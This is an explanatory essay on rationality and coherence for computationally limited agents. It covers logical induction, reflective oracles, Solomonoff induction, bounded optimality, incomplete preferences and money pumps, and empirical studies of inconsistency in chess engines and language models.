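If the agent's credence in φ lies strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that it does. For G, the only possible credence is 0.5. The agent is certain that this credence lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and also between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it gives a credence of 0.5 to the possibility that the value is below 0.5. This equals its credence in G, so there is no contradiction.

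The margin of error can be as small as we like, but never zero. For every positive fraction, the agent is certain that its credence in G differs from 0.5 by less than that fraction. Yet its credence that the two differ at all is at least 0.5, because G can be true only if they do. The agent therefore breaks Gaifman's rule that the credence in a general claim should match the credences in its instances.

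This is a small concession, since, as Christiano and his co-authors point out, most meaningful claims already have to be treated as matters of probability. The demand on computation is far greater. Their proof shows that suitable credences exist but not how to calculate them, and no program could calculate them, because they are coherent about all of arithmetic. The dam controller also needs a reason to rely on its credences, which is different from knowing what they are.

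### Trusting tomorrow's prices

Logical inductors come closer to trust, and a program can compute their prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor learns what its own prices are. Suppose a quick program writes a claim for each day, such as "today's price for this sentence is between 0.60 and 0.70". In the long run, the inductor's prices approach 1 for the true claims and 0 for the false ones, except where the price in question is too close to an endpoint of the claimed range.

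The inductor treats paradoxical sentences much as Christiano's agent does. Suppose each day brings a new sentence that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 0.80. A trader could be sure of a profit by buying the sentence if its price were clearly below 0.80, or by selling it if the price were clearly above. The prices therefore approach 0.80 so closely that no permitted trader can predict whether they will be above or below it.

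An inductor also learns to set today's price equal to the price it expects on a later day, which is a long-run version of the reflection principle. A stronger theorem shows that it learns to trust its later prices. If it supposes that a sentence's later price will be above 0.95, its price for the sentence today under that supposition is at least about 0.95, even if it currently considers the sentence unlikely. So a controller with such prices could rely on next week's judgement that a gate is safe without first working out the reasons.

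The theorem allows for cases in which the inductor should not trust a later price. One example is the sentence "next week's price for this sentence will be below 0.5". If next week's price will be 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor's price conditional on that should be close to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues handle such cases by replacing the sharp cut-off with a gradual one, so that a later price counts as "above 0.5" to a degree that increases as the price rises through a narrow band. The inductor can then trust its later prices in general and still expect them to be wrong about a sentence built to make them wrong.

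Gödel's theorem still limits inductors. An inductor that learns from the theorems of Peano arithmetic comes to expect that any particular computation will fail to find a contradiction in the axioms. But the probability it assigns to the axioms being consistent stays below 1, because the axioms can neither prove nor disprove this. The inductor also learns to trust itself only in the long run, so it may not yet do so on any given day. The known algorithm is far too slow to use.

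Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version. They prove that certain agents that maximise expected utility trust their later selves without knowing exactly what those selves will do. However, the proof limits each modification to the agent's response in a single situation. It also assumes that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, though a weaker player watching a stronger one can rarely judge the next move that well in advance.

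### Answering at random on the threshold

An agent that predicts other agents may have to predict how they predict it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the problem with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power that can read each other's code. If the first were going to choose heads, the second would predict this and choose tails. The first would predict that and choose tails as well. One player loses whatever they choose, so they can't both predict correctly and choose the winning response. If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

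A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will stop, does not solve the problem. A player with this device could predict an ordinary program but not, in general, an opponent that also had the device.

Fallenstein and colleagues instead imagine an oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult it. A question consists of a program M, which always stops and returns 0 or 1, and a fraction p. The oracle answers 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p, and 0 if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. A program could try to cause a contradiction by asking whether it will return 1 with probability above 0.5 and then doing the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids this by answering 0 or 1 with equal probability. The program then returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, so the oracle is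 allowed to answer at random.

A program can still use this oracle to estimate a probability closely. It can ask whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the range of possible values with each question. After ten questions, the range is less than a thousandth wide. But no number of questions is certain to show that a probability is exactly 0.5, which a program would need to know to construct a contradiction.

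In Matching Pennies, each player asks the oracle which choice has the higher expected payoff. If either player were more likely to choose heads than tails, the other would have a definite best reply, and the same contradiction as before would follow. So both choose heads with probability 0.5. Each is then indifferent between the two choices, and the randomness in their play comes from the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any such game, players who use the oracle play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

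No program can do what a reflective oracle does. But Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that a program can approach the behaviour of a suitable oracle in the limit, though it cannot determine at any point how close it is.

### Learners that cannot imagine themselves

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the standard model of a learner with unlimited computing power. It predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, by combining the predictions of a vast class of hypotheses. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) begins with a simple version in which the hypotheses are all the computable probability distributions over sequences. Each hypothesis starts with a positive weight and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts.

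We can measure how well a forecaster predicts a binary sequence by giving it a loss of log₂(1/q) bits at each step, where q is the probability it gave to the digit that occurred. A forecast of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and a certain, correct forecast has a loss of 0. If a hypothesis starts with weight w in a mixture, the mixture's total loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the sequence. For a weight of 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits.

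No program can provide this guarantee. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence in which each bit is one to which the predictor gives a probability of 0.5 or less. If it gives 1 a probability of 0.7, the next bit is 0. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so one of the computable hypotheses predicts it perfectly. But the predictor's loss is at least 1 bit at every step, so its total loss grows without limit. The mixture's total loss would stay bounded, so the mixture is not computable and is not one of its own hypotheses. Sterkenburg traces this argument to Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to devise a universal inductive logic.

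Solomonoff's better-known version adds hypotheses that may stop producing bits. A program can list this larger class, and the mixture belongs to it in the sense that a program can approach from below the probability the mixture gives to any finite sequence. However, the prediction for the next bit is a ratio of two such probabilities. This ratio can rise or fall as the estimates improve, so a program can compute the prediction only in the limit. An oracle for the halting problem makes these predictions computable, but the same difficulty reappears for the larger class of hypotheses that use the oracle, and again at every higher level.

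Marcus Hutter's AIXI model turns this kind of learner into an agent. It considers all the environments that a program could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it does not consider environments that contain a second AIXI. Two AIXI agents, though among the most powerful learners in the theory, would therefore each lack the correct hypothesis about the other.

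Game theorists know this as the grain of truth problem, after a 1993 paper by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Players who update their beliefs by the rules of probability learn to predict one another if each gives positive probability to what the others actually do. Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem with reflective oracles. They construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for players who don't know which of these strategies they face. Each player can then treat the others as learners like itself. The same method gives an agent consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

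### What a self-including predictor can learn

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that a predictor that belongs to its own class can learn patterns that the ordinary one can miss. Suppose that every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The sequence as a whole is then uncomputable, so the usual guarantees do not apply. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this simple rule. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose odd bits that would keep misleading it about the even ones. (A version whose probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 does learn the rule.)

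Kusum's predictor learns the rule because its class includes a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on odd bits. A machine can obtain those forecasts from the oracle. The predictor's total loss can exceed this hypothesis's loss by only a fixed number of bits. The two have the same loss on odd bits, and the hypothesis has none on even bits, so the predictor's total loss on even bits can't exceed that fixed number. Its probability for the correct even bit therefore tends to 1, and if the fixed number is 20, that probability can be 0.5 or less at most 20 times.

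The result also covers rules that give only a range of probabilities for the next bit. If a rule requires the probability of a 1 to be between 0.6 and 0.8, the predictor's forecasts approach that range, whatever else happens in the sequence. Kusum proves that the predictor's forecasts match the observed frequencies in the long run on every sequence. Kusum also constructs a version of the predictor whose probabilities let a program recover every hypothesis in the class.

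All this depends on an oracle that no program can fully replace. Sterkenburg's objection to Solomonoff's predictions also applies here. Anyone who uses a value that a program only approaches in the limit has to decide when to stop and act. If a program makes that decision, the resulting predictor is computable, and it will fail to predict some computable sequence.

### Limits on combinations of abilities

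Some combinations of abilities are therefore impossible at any level of power. No agent that reasons in a single consistent theory of the kind described can prove that everything it proves is true, however fast it is. No program can learn every computable pattern. No agent can know its credences exactly and remain coherent about sentences like G. But each limit allows a weaker ability that may be good enough, such as a high credence instead of a proof, or an answer that is reliable except on the threshold.

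Löb's theorem also complicates the idea that greater consistency is always an advantage. An inconsistent controller could approve any successor, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own reliability. A consistent controller's theory cannot prove its own full reliability, so engineers who found such a proof would have to conclude that the theory was inconsistent.

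## Which inconsistencies a limited agent should tolerate

A finite agent cannot remove every inconsistency from its beliefs, so it has to choose which ones to look for. Searching takes time that it could use for something else, and many inconsistencies would never affect what it does. Some philosophers, economists and computer scientists therefore judge a limited agent by the procedure it follows, even if the procedure leaves some of its beliefs inconsistent.

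### How much checking is enough?

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that finding the best option is often too much work for a person. To find the best flat, someone would have to list every flat on the market, value each one and estimate the chance of getting it. Simon proposed "satisficing", which means deciding what would be good enough and taking the first option that meets that standard. On a common reading, he meant this as the correct way for people to make decisions, not as a second best. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, working out a sensible standard may take as much effort as looking for the best option.

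Cherniak similarly relaxed the demand for consistency. He required only that a rational agent sometimes remove some of the inconsistencies that arise in its beliefs, because people often have better things to do than keep their beliefs perfectly consistent. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that conditions like this are too weak. An agent that removed a few contradictions every Tuesday and ignored them for the rest of the week would meet Cherniak's condition.

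### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give a more exact standard. They treat an agent as a machine M that runs a program l. Let L be the set of all programs that M can run, and let E be the environments the agent might face, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the expected value of what happens if M runs l in those environments, as measured by the designer's goals. The agent has bounded optimality if its program is

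l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L.

In words, no other program would do better on that machine in those environments. Perfect rationality is a higher standard, because the agent must do at least as well as every possible pattern of behaviour, including those no program could produce in time. A chess program that searches every line to the end will find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock.

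Some program always meets the weaker standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, about 2 to the power of 67 million, so at least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess, even if nobody knows which. No program, however, can be fully coherent about arithmetic.

Comparing whole programs also avoids a regress. In 1971 I. J. Good suggested that agents should maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and effort that deliberation takes. But working out how long to deliberate also takes time, and it can be harder than the original decision. A program can instead follow a fixed policy, such as never spending more than a minute on a move. Under the definition, that policy is judged by its results across all the situations the agent is likely to meet.

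The definition does not mention beliefs, and Russell and Subramanian deliberately leave open whether an agent reasons logically, or thinks at all. One of their examples is a machine that must read the address on each letter and sort it before the next letter arrives. It runs several reading procedures in turn, and when time is up it follows the best one that has finished. Two procedures might read the same postcode differently, and the machine would never reconcile the two readings.

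In one calculation, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. Running the procedures in that order gives an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The first term covers deadlines between the second and seventh seconds, when only the first procedure has finished, and the second term covers later deadlines. Starting with the most accurate procedure, which takes 7 seconds, would give only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

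Critics object that theories of bounded rationality make rationality depend too much on context. Bounded optimality does depend on the machine and the environment, so two agents with the same evidence can both be right to check their beliefs to different extents. The philosopher Thorstad defends these theories in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, using an approach from cognitive science, where researchers have long studied how people make good use of limited resources.

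### When a check is worth making

Russell and Subramanian prove that if every second of computing loses the same amount of value, the best program runs the one procedure whose quality minus the value lost to computing time is highest. We can judge consistency checks in the same way. Suppose an agent's beliefs involve 20 independent propositions, and there is a one-in-ten chance that they conflict in a way that would lose it 20 units of value, so its expected loss without a check is 2 units. A full check would go through all 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of true and false and would find any conflict in time to prevent the loss. If running the check would itself lose the agent 3 units, the agent should not run it.

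If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the check costs 0.3 and is worth making. But if the agent also learns more, so that its beliefs involve 30 propositions, the number of combinations grows 1,024-fold and the full check costs about 307. The agent should then skip it again, unless the expected loss has grown to match.

It may still be worth making a partial check. Suppose a quick check compares the beliefs two at a time, costs 0.01 at the original price and prevents half the expected loss. The table adds the cost of each policy to the expected loss that remains, assuming that the loss without any check is still 2 when the agent has more beliefs:

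| | No check | Quick check | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 propositions | 2 | 1.01 | 3 |
| 20 propositions, computing ten times cheaper | 2 | about 1.00 | 0.3 |
| 30 propositions, computing ten times cheaper | 2 | about 1.00 | about 307 |

The agent should make the quick check in the first and third cases and the full check in the second. In the third case it gets ten times as much computing power for the same cost as in the first, but it should still tolerate the same kind of hidden conflict because it has more beliefs to reconcile.

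A better algorithm can change these figures far more than cheaper hardware does. If the 30 propositions fall into three unconnected groups of ten, checking them group by group costs less than 0.001. So whether a more capable agent should tolerate more or less inconsistency depends on its speed, the methods it knows, and how its beliefs are connected.

The calculation also requires knowing the expected loss. An agent that has never checked its beliefs may not know how often they conflict. It could estimate this by fully checking a few small groups of beliefs chosen at random, though this would miss conflicts that only appear when many beliefs are combined.

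### Good procedures, inconsistent results

Thorstad (2021) argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that limited agents regularly have to choose between ways of thinking that are likely to make their beliefs coherent and ways that are likely to make them accurate. An example shows how this can be true even if, as the accuracy argument holds, for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is always more accurate.

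Suppose a forecaster predicts storms from air pressure and rain from the clouds. Both rules work well, but one morning they give a credence of 0.5 in a storm and 0.4 in rain. Every storm brings rain, so these credences are incoherent. The forecaster could guarantee coherence by using only the clouds and always giving a storm a quarter of the credence in rain, but this would waste the information from air pressure. It would be better to keep both rules and move both credences to 0.45, which reduces the squared error in every possible case. This repair is quick for two credences, but for thousands of connected ones it might take longer than the forecaster has. An idealised agent would not face this trade-off between coherence and using more information, because it comes from the limit on computation.

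Anchoring bias is another case. People often estimate a quantity by starting from a number they have in mind, called an anchor, and adjusting it. Suppose someone estimates the number of steps in a tower this way and stops when further adjustment no longer seems worth the effort. They might stop at 180 if they start from 100, and at 220 if they start from 400. If the tower has 200 steps, either estimate is good enough for deciding whether to climb it. But the same person could give one estimate today and the other tomorrow, and the two estimates can't both be right. In *Inquiry under bounds*, Thorstad argues that many anchoring biases result from fully rational procedures like this one.

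Limited memory can also make an agent's beliefs inconsistent over time. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulate an agent that sees an object in one room of a maze and then has to walk to the matching end of a T-shaped corridor. On the way, its memory of the object may fade or change, so its belief about where to go can shift even though it has seen nothing new. At each moment, the agent works out what follows from what it remembers and tends to choose the action that then looks best. An observer who knew what the agent had seen would think some of those choices foolish.

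This approach, known as computational or resource rationality, explains apparent mistakes as good decisions under limits. It could explain away any mistake if the theorist could invent a suitable limit afterwards. Zhu and colleagues reduce this freedom by estimating the agent's memory from its behaviour, and in their simulations fewer than 100 steps were enough. But they specify in advance what kind of memory failure to look for, and nobody could be sure which kind a real person has.

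In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig find little evidence that violations of coherence harm people, or that people fail to learn to avoid the violations that do. They add that rules of behaviour that suit an environment well can lead to incoherence. The lack of evidence of harm is roughly what we would expect from the betting theorems if the violations are small, since the guaranteed loss is proportional to the incoherence, but it does not show that large violations are harmless.

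### Is it always better to be closer to coherence?

Other philosophers accept that nobody can be fully coherent but keep coherence as the ideal. In 1996 Lyle Zynda compared it to the specification for a cylindrical part. No machinist can make a perfect cylinder, but the specification still shows which parts are better, and it gives the industry a reason to improve its lathes. Similarly, people might have a duty to become more coherent as their abilities improve.

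The comparison works only if being nearly coherent has benefits. *Settling the Unsettled*, a discussion of Julia Staffel's work, distinguishes goods that bring more benefit the closer one gets to them from goods like a dream job, where the second-best candidate gets nothing. Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that coherence is the first kind of good, because less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action.

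Glauber De Bona and Staffel gave a precise version of this argument in 2017. They measure incoherence as the distance from an agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones, using a distance measure that matches the chosen accuracy score. They prove that if the score is convex, as squared error is, moving any part of the way straight toward the nearest coherent credences reduces the error in every possible world. In the rain example, lowering both credences from 0.6 to 0.55 reduces the squared error from 0.52 to 0.505, whether or not it rains. An agent that can't make a complete repair can still benefit from a partial one.

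Moves in other directions have no such guarantee. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.6 in rain, and the person with 0.6 and 0.6 considers three repairs, all of them fully coherent:

| Credences in rain and dry | Error if it rains | Error if it is dry | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 (no repair) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
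| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The last repair removes all the incoherence but increases the expected error, because it lowers the credence that the evidence supported. The best repair, 0.6 and 0.4, is not the one that De Bona and Staffel's theorem supports, and an agent can find it only by looking at the evidence as well as the conflict. So becoming more coherent does not always make an agent more accurate. An agent that notices an inconsistency but can't tell which belief is wrong might do better to adjust both equally than to drop one at random.

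It is harder to show that greater coherence makes an agent's credences guide action better than to show that it makes them more accurate. Staffel argues that the right kind of move towards coherence also makes an agent less vulnerable to Dutch books. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks this argument needs a small change, because how hard an agent is to exploit doesn't measure how well its credences guide decisions.

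*Unsettled Thoughts* and Russell and Subramanian's definition are less opposed than they look. A measure of incoherence shows how much guaranteed accuracy an agent is missing, but not how much computation the agent would need to gain it. Finding the nearest coherent credences is at least as hard as checking whether the present ones are coherent, and no known method can check this quickly in every case. An agent could therefore be far from coherent and still be running the best program for its machine. *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality* (2024) similarly concludes that an imperfect agent's best available option can be to have attitudes that don't fit together.

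### Consistent choices that serve the agent badly

Limits on computation also affect the consistency of preferences. Suppose an investor cares about total income, dislikes risk and thinks rain and dry weather equally likely. The investor has to make two choices:

1. Take 4 for certain, or 10 if it rains.
2. Take 4 for certain, or 10 if it stays dry.

Considering each choice separately, the investor takes the certain 4 both times and ends up with 8. Taking both gambles would have brought in 10 whatever the weather. Economists use the term "narrow choice bracketing" for the habit of considering decisions one at a time.

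With two choices, the investor can easily compare all four combinations. With 300, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) asks what an agent can do in such cases if it has to choose in polynomial time. He counts choices as rational if they maximise the expected value of some utility function, even if that function doesn't match what the agent wants. The investor's two safe choices are rational in this sense, because they maximise a function that scores each payment separately and adds up the scores.

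Camara proves that if P does not equal NP, an investor who treats all sources of income alike must score each source separately, because any other utility function makes some sets of choices too hard to optimise. An investor whose utility depends only on total income can therefore choose rationally and quickly in every case only if they are indifferent to risk.

Camara also considers goods that are not interchangeable. A shopper's need for sunscreen or a winter coat depends on where they live, so they could work out what they would buy in each town and then choose a town. Decisions are still quick to optimise when they affect each other in only a few such ways. Camara argued that rational and tractable choices must always have a structure like this, but his proof assumed the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT would take exponential time even with a separate program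 for each problem size. The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October 2026 solve 3-SAT faster than that, so his conclusion now needs a different argument.

His most important result for limited agents relies on a different assumption, somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, instead of that hypothesis. Under this assumption, for many goals, no polynomial-time method can both satisfy the axioms of expected utility and guarantee the agent any fixed fraction of the best possible result. Other polynomial-time methods, which violate the axioms, guarantee at least half of it.

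These results concern the worst case. In the later article *Tractable Choice*, Camara describes a method that solves 99% of problems in a minute but would need a year for the rest. A sensible agent would stop after a minute and settle for less than the best choice in the remaining 1%. The standard definition of rationality requires the best choice every time, so this agent does not count as rational. Camara takes this as a reason to change the definition.

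An observer may be unable to tell that a consistent agent has limits. In *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010), Echenique, Golovin and Wierman studied records of what consumers buy at various prices and budgets. Maximising a utility function within a budget can be computationally hard, but they proved that whenever some utility function fits a record, one that is easy to maximise also fits it. Limits on computation therefore don't change which purchase records the theory of utility maximisation allows.

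This is compatible with Camara's results, which concern choices under risk and a rule that must work for every possible menu. A program can store the best answers for any finite list of menus, so a flawless record of past choices is weak evidence that an agent could optimise every new choice it might face.

### Inconsistencies that change a decision

An agent can safely ignore an inconsistency that affects all its options equally. If it values one experiment at 10 and another at 8, an inconsistency in its predictions that adds 3 to both values doesn't change which one it picks. If the inconsistency adds 3 only to the second, the values become 10 and 11, and the agent picks the wrong one. Reason and colleagues formalise this idea for statistical models used to choose which data to collect next. They call a model "action coherent" if replacing its present prediction with the average of its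 expected future predictions would leave the choice unchanged.

In a test of eight approximate models in 1,000 artificial environments, two formulas that agree for every coherent model disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. A third formula disagreed with one of these two on only 1% to 20% of decisions, so a user can avoid much of the problem by choosing a formula that is less sensitive to incoherence.

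Two of the models were about equally incoherent overall. The formulas disagreed on 80% of one model's decisions but 26% of the other's, and the average disagreement harmed the first model's later predictions more than eight times as much as the second's. Across the tests, the harm from a disagreement depended on the model's accuracy and was not correlated with its incoherence.

Accurate models can be incoherent. One of two versions of TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, made the most accurate predictions on seven of eight real datasets. But on every classification dataset, TabPFN was at least ten times as incoherent as a simpler method that was nearly coherent and generally less accurate. Someone who needs only predictions would have good reason to prefer TabPFN.

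Within a single model, though, reducing incoherence can help a lot. In another experiment, a model started with 25 data points and chose 100 more, one at a time. It used an approximation that ignored correlations between the quantities it was estimating, which made its predictions incoherent. With one of the formulas, it learned less from the data it chose than it would have from random data, but with the other it did almost as well as a model that made no approximation.

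Reason and colleagues then kept the first formula and made the model's predictions coherent for a random share of the data it could choose from. The model's results improved steadily as the share grew, and a small share was enough to recover most of the loss. They showed this only in a simple setting. Where this result holds, an agent that can't make all its predictions coherent could get most of the benefit by correcting a small random sample of the predictions that its next choice depends on.

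## Whether more capable systems are more consistent

If an inconsistency causes an agent visible losses, both the agent and anyone trying to improve it have a reason to remove the inconsistency. Arbital's article on sufficiently optimised agents uses this idea to predict that humans will be unable to foresee such mistakes in a very capable machine. In recent years, researchers have measured how consistent existing AI systems are, and whether the larger and more accurate ones are more consistent.

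### From visible losses to apparent coherence

The argument begins with behaviour that is wasteful by the agent's own standards. Suppose someone prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to a city they prefer to the one they are in. If they start in Berkeley, three rides leave them back in Berkeley, $150 poorer. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

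A less obvious example is the Allais paradox. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. These preferences can't both maximise expected value, whatever fixed values the prizes are given, because the second choice is the same as the first, except with only a 10% chance of getting to play.

Two ten-sided dice produce a number from 00 to 99. One gamble pays $1 million on 90 to 99, the other pays $5 million on 91 to 99, and a switch, initially set to the first, determines which one is played. A person with the usual preferences pays a cent to switch to the second gamble. The die for the tens digit is then rolled. If it shows a 9, the $1 million is certain and the $5 million has a 90% chance, so the person pays another cent to switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have won the same prize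 and saved two cents. If the die shows any other digit, neither gamble pays and the person has wasted one cent.

Arbital argues that strong optimisation would remove behaviour like this. The agent might notice that it is wasting money, its programmers might notice, or a training process might reward versions of the agent that waste less. Nobody has to aim at coherence, as long as something detects the losses. If a human can predict a violation, finding it takes little computation, so a far more capable agent could have found it too, and it is worth removing if it is large enough to matter. We should therefore be unable to name in advance any large violation that such an agent will commit.

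The article does not predict full coherence, on the grounds that it would take too many resources. Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 in a mathematical claim A. Someone then asks for its credence in "A and B", where B is a lemma that would help to prove A. Thinking about B makes a proof of A look more likely, and the agent answers 0.5. "A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone, so the two credences are incoherent, even though the agent may never have held both at the same moment.

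Cases like this leave two weaker predictions. The first is that advanced agents might strictly follow some version of probability theory designed for limited reasoners. The article acknowledges a large gap here, because it cannot specify that version. Logical induction is a candidate, but its guarantees hold only in the long run. The article therefore prefers to base any practical conclusions on the second prediction, that humans will not be able to foresee specific large violations.

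That prediction depends on the observer as much as the agent. A beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's mistakes at chess, but a player stronger than the grandmaster can. Similarly, an agent might appear coherent to us while having thousands of incoherent credences that only a faster mind could find.

Arbital lists several ways in which even this prediction could fail:

- Some violations may do the agent no harm, so they are not worth even a little computation.
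- The process that makes an agent capable might overlook one kind of violation, and the agent might tolerate it too.
- Builders might run fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of computing power and prevent the resulting system from improving itself.
- There may be something better than probability theory and decision theory that humans have not discovered.
- There are so many possible designs for a mind that some probably escape the argument.

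The article concludes that a plan for building AI safely should not depend on advanced agents being coherent unless it has other safeguards.

### Preferences with gaps

The taxi and the dice are meant to support a broader claim, that an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility or else choose dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems cited for this claim proves it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms, but it does not mention losses. The Dutch book theorems concern losses, but they constrain credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes two of the four axioms.

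Thornley focuses on one of those two, completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference with the extra dollar, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

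A money pump can exploit gaps in an agent's preferences. An agent that has an egg and a dollar may swap both for an album if it has no preference either way. It may then swap the album for the egg alone, again having no preference between them. It now has the egg without the dollar, which it likes less than what it started with.

However, nothing in the agent's preferences forces it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, the agent would refuse the egg alone. This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, under three assumptions. The agent's strict preferences must be transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), it must know which trades are coming, and it must be able to predict its own later choices. The policy would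 conflict with the agent's preferences if it ruled out X for being worse than the egg and the dollar, and left only Y, which the agent liked even less than X. But then both options would be worse than what the agent had given up, and an agent that looked ahead would never have made that trade.

Yudkowsky replied that an agent with no preference between two goods would not object if he swapped them in whichever direction completed a money pump. This would force the agent's preferences to be complete, and the rest of the argument would follow from the complete class theorem. He also asked for an example of behaviour that was incoherent but not dominated. Even a rock avoids dominated choices, he pointed out, because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that an agent with his policy would object to some of the swaps. He added that a rock can be described as indifferent between all options,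 which makes its preferences complete.

John Wentworth, another writer on AI, argued that agents would tend to close the gaps in their preferences. An agent with gaps is like a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can veto any trade. Suppose the committee has only the egg and could swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. A member who ranks the album below the egg vetoes the first trade, so the committee misses a dollar that every member wants. The members would gain by agreeing in advance to allow such trades, and these agreements would complete the committee's preferences. Thornley replied that the problem is that the members judge each trade separately. An agent that looked ahead could accept the album as a step towards getting the egg and the dollar, and still have gaps.

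Thornley is right about what the theorems state, and his policy does avoid the losses. But it does not protect the taxi passenger, whose strict preferences run in a circle, and it does not address the arguments about credences. The policy also requires memory and foresight, and a more capable agent would presumably have more of both. Greater capability might therefore make gaps in preferences safer to keep, contrary to the optimisation argument.

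### Do errors repeat from run to run?

In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tested a chess engine that plays better than any human and found that it sometimes gave opposite evaluations of positions that are equivalent under the rules of chess. A person who isn't good at chess can test for this kind of mistake by comparing the engine's evaluations of symmetric positions. The engine still won its games, so the mistakes may have been too rare or too harmless for its training to remove.

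More recent tests mostly concern language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that gets something wrong makes the same mistake every time. They put each question to a model repeatedly, at least 30 times in most tests, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. The share of the error that comes from variance is what Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence. For example, suppose the right answer is 50:

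| Answers on repeated runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Half 50, half 70 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Half 40, half 60 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

This measures inconsistency between runs, not contradiction among beliefs. A model that always gave credence 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to dry weather would have no variance, although its credences are incoherent. Another model could give coherent credences in each run but different ones every time, and all its error might come from variance.

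The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In all of them, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than usual had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy. But when the team used the developers' settings to allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but one model. Averaging several answers reduced it more. Averaging ten cuts the variance to about a tenth and doesn't change the bias, but an agent acting in the world can rarely try something ten times and average the results.

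The team tested the Qwen3 family of models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error came from variance.

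Error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance, can be higher for a larger model even when its answers vary less. For example, if bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10, but error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%.

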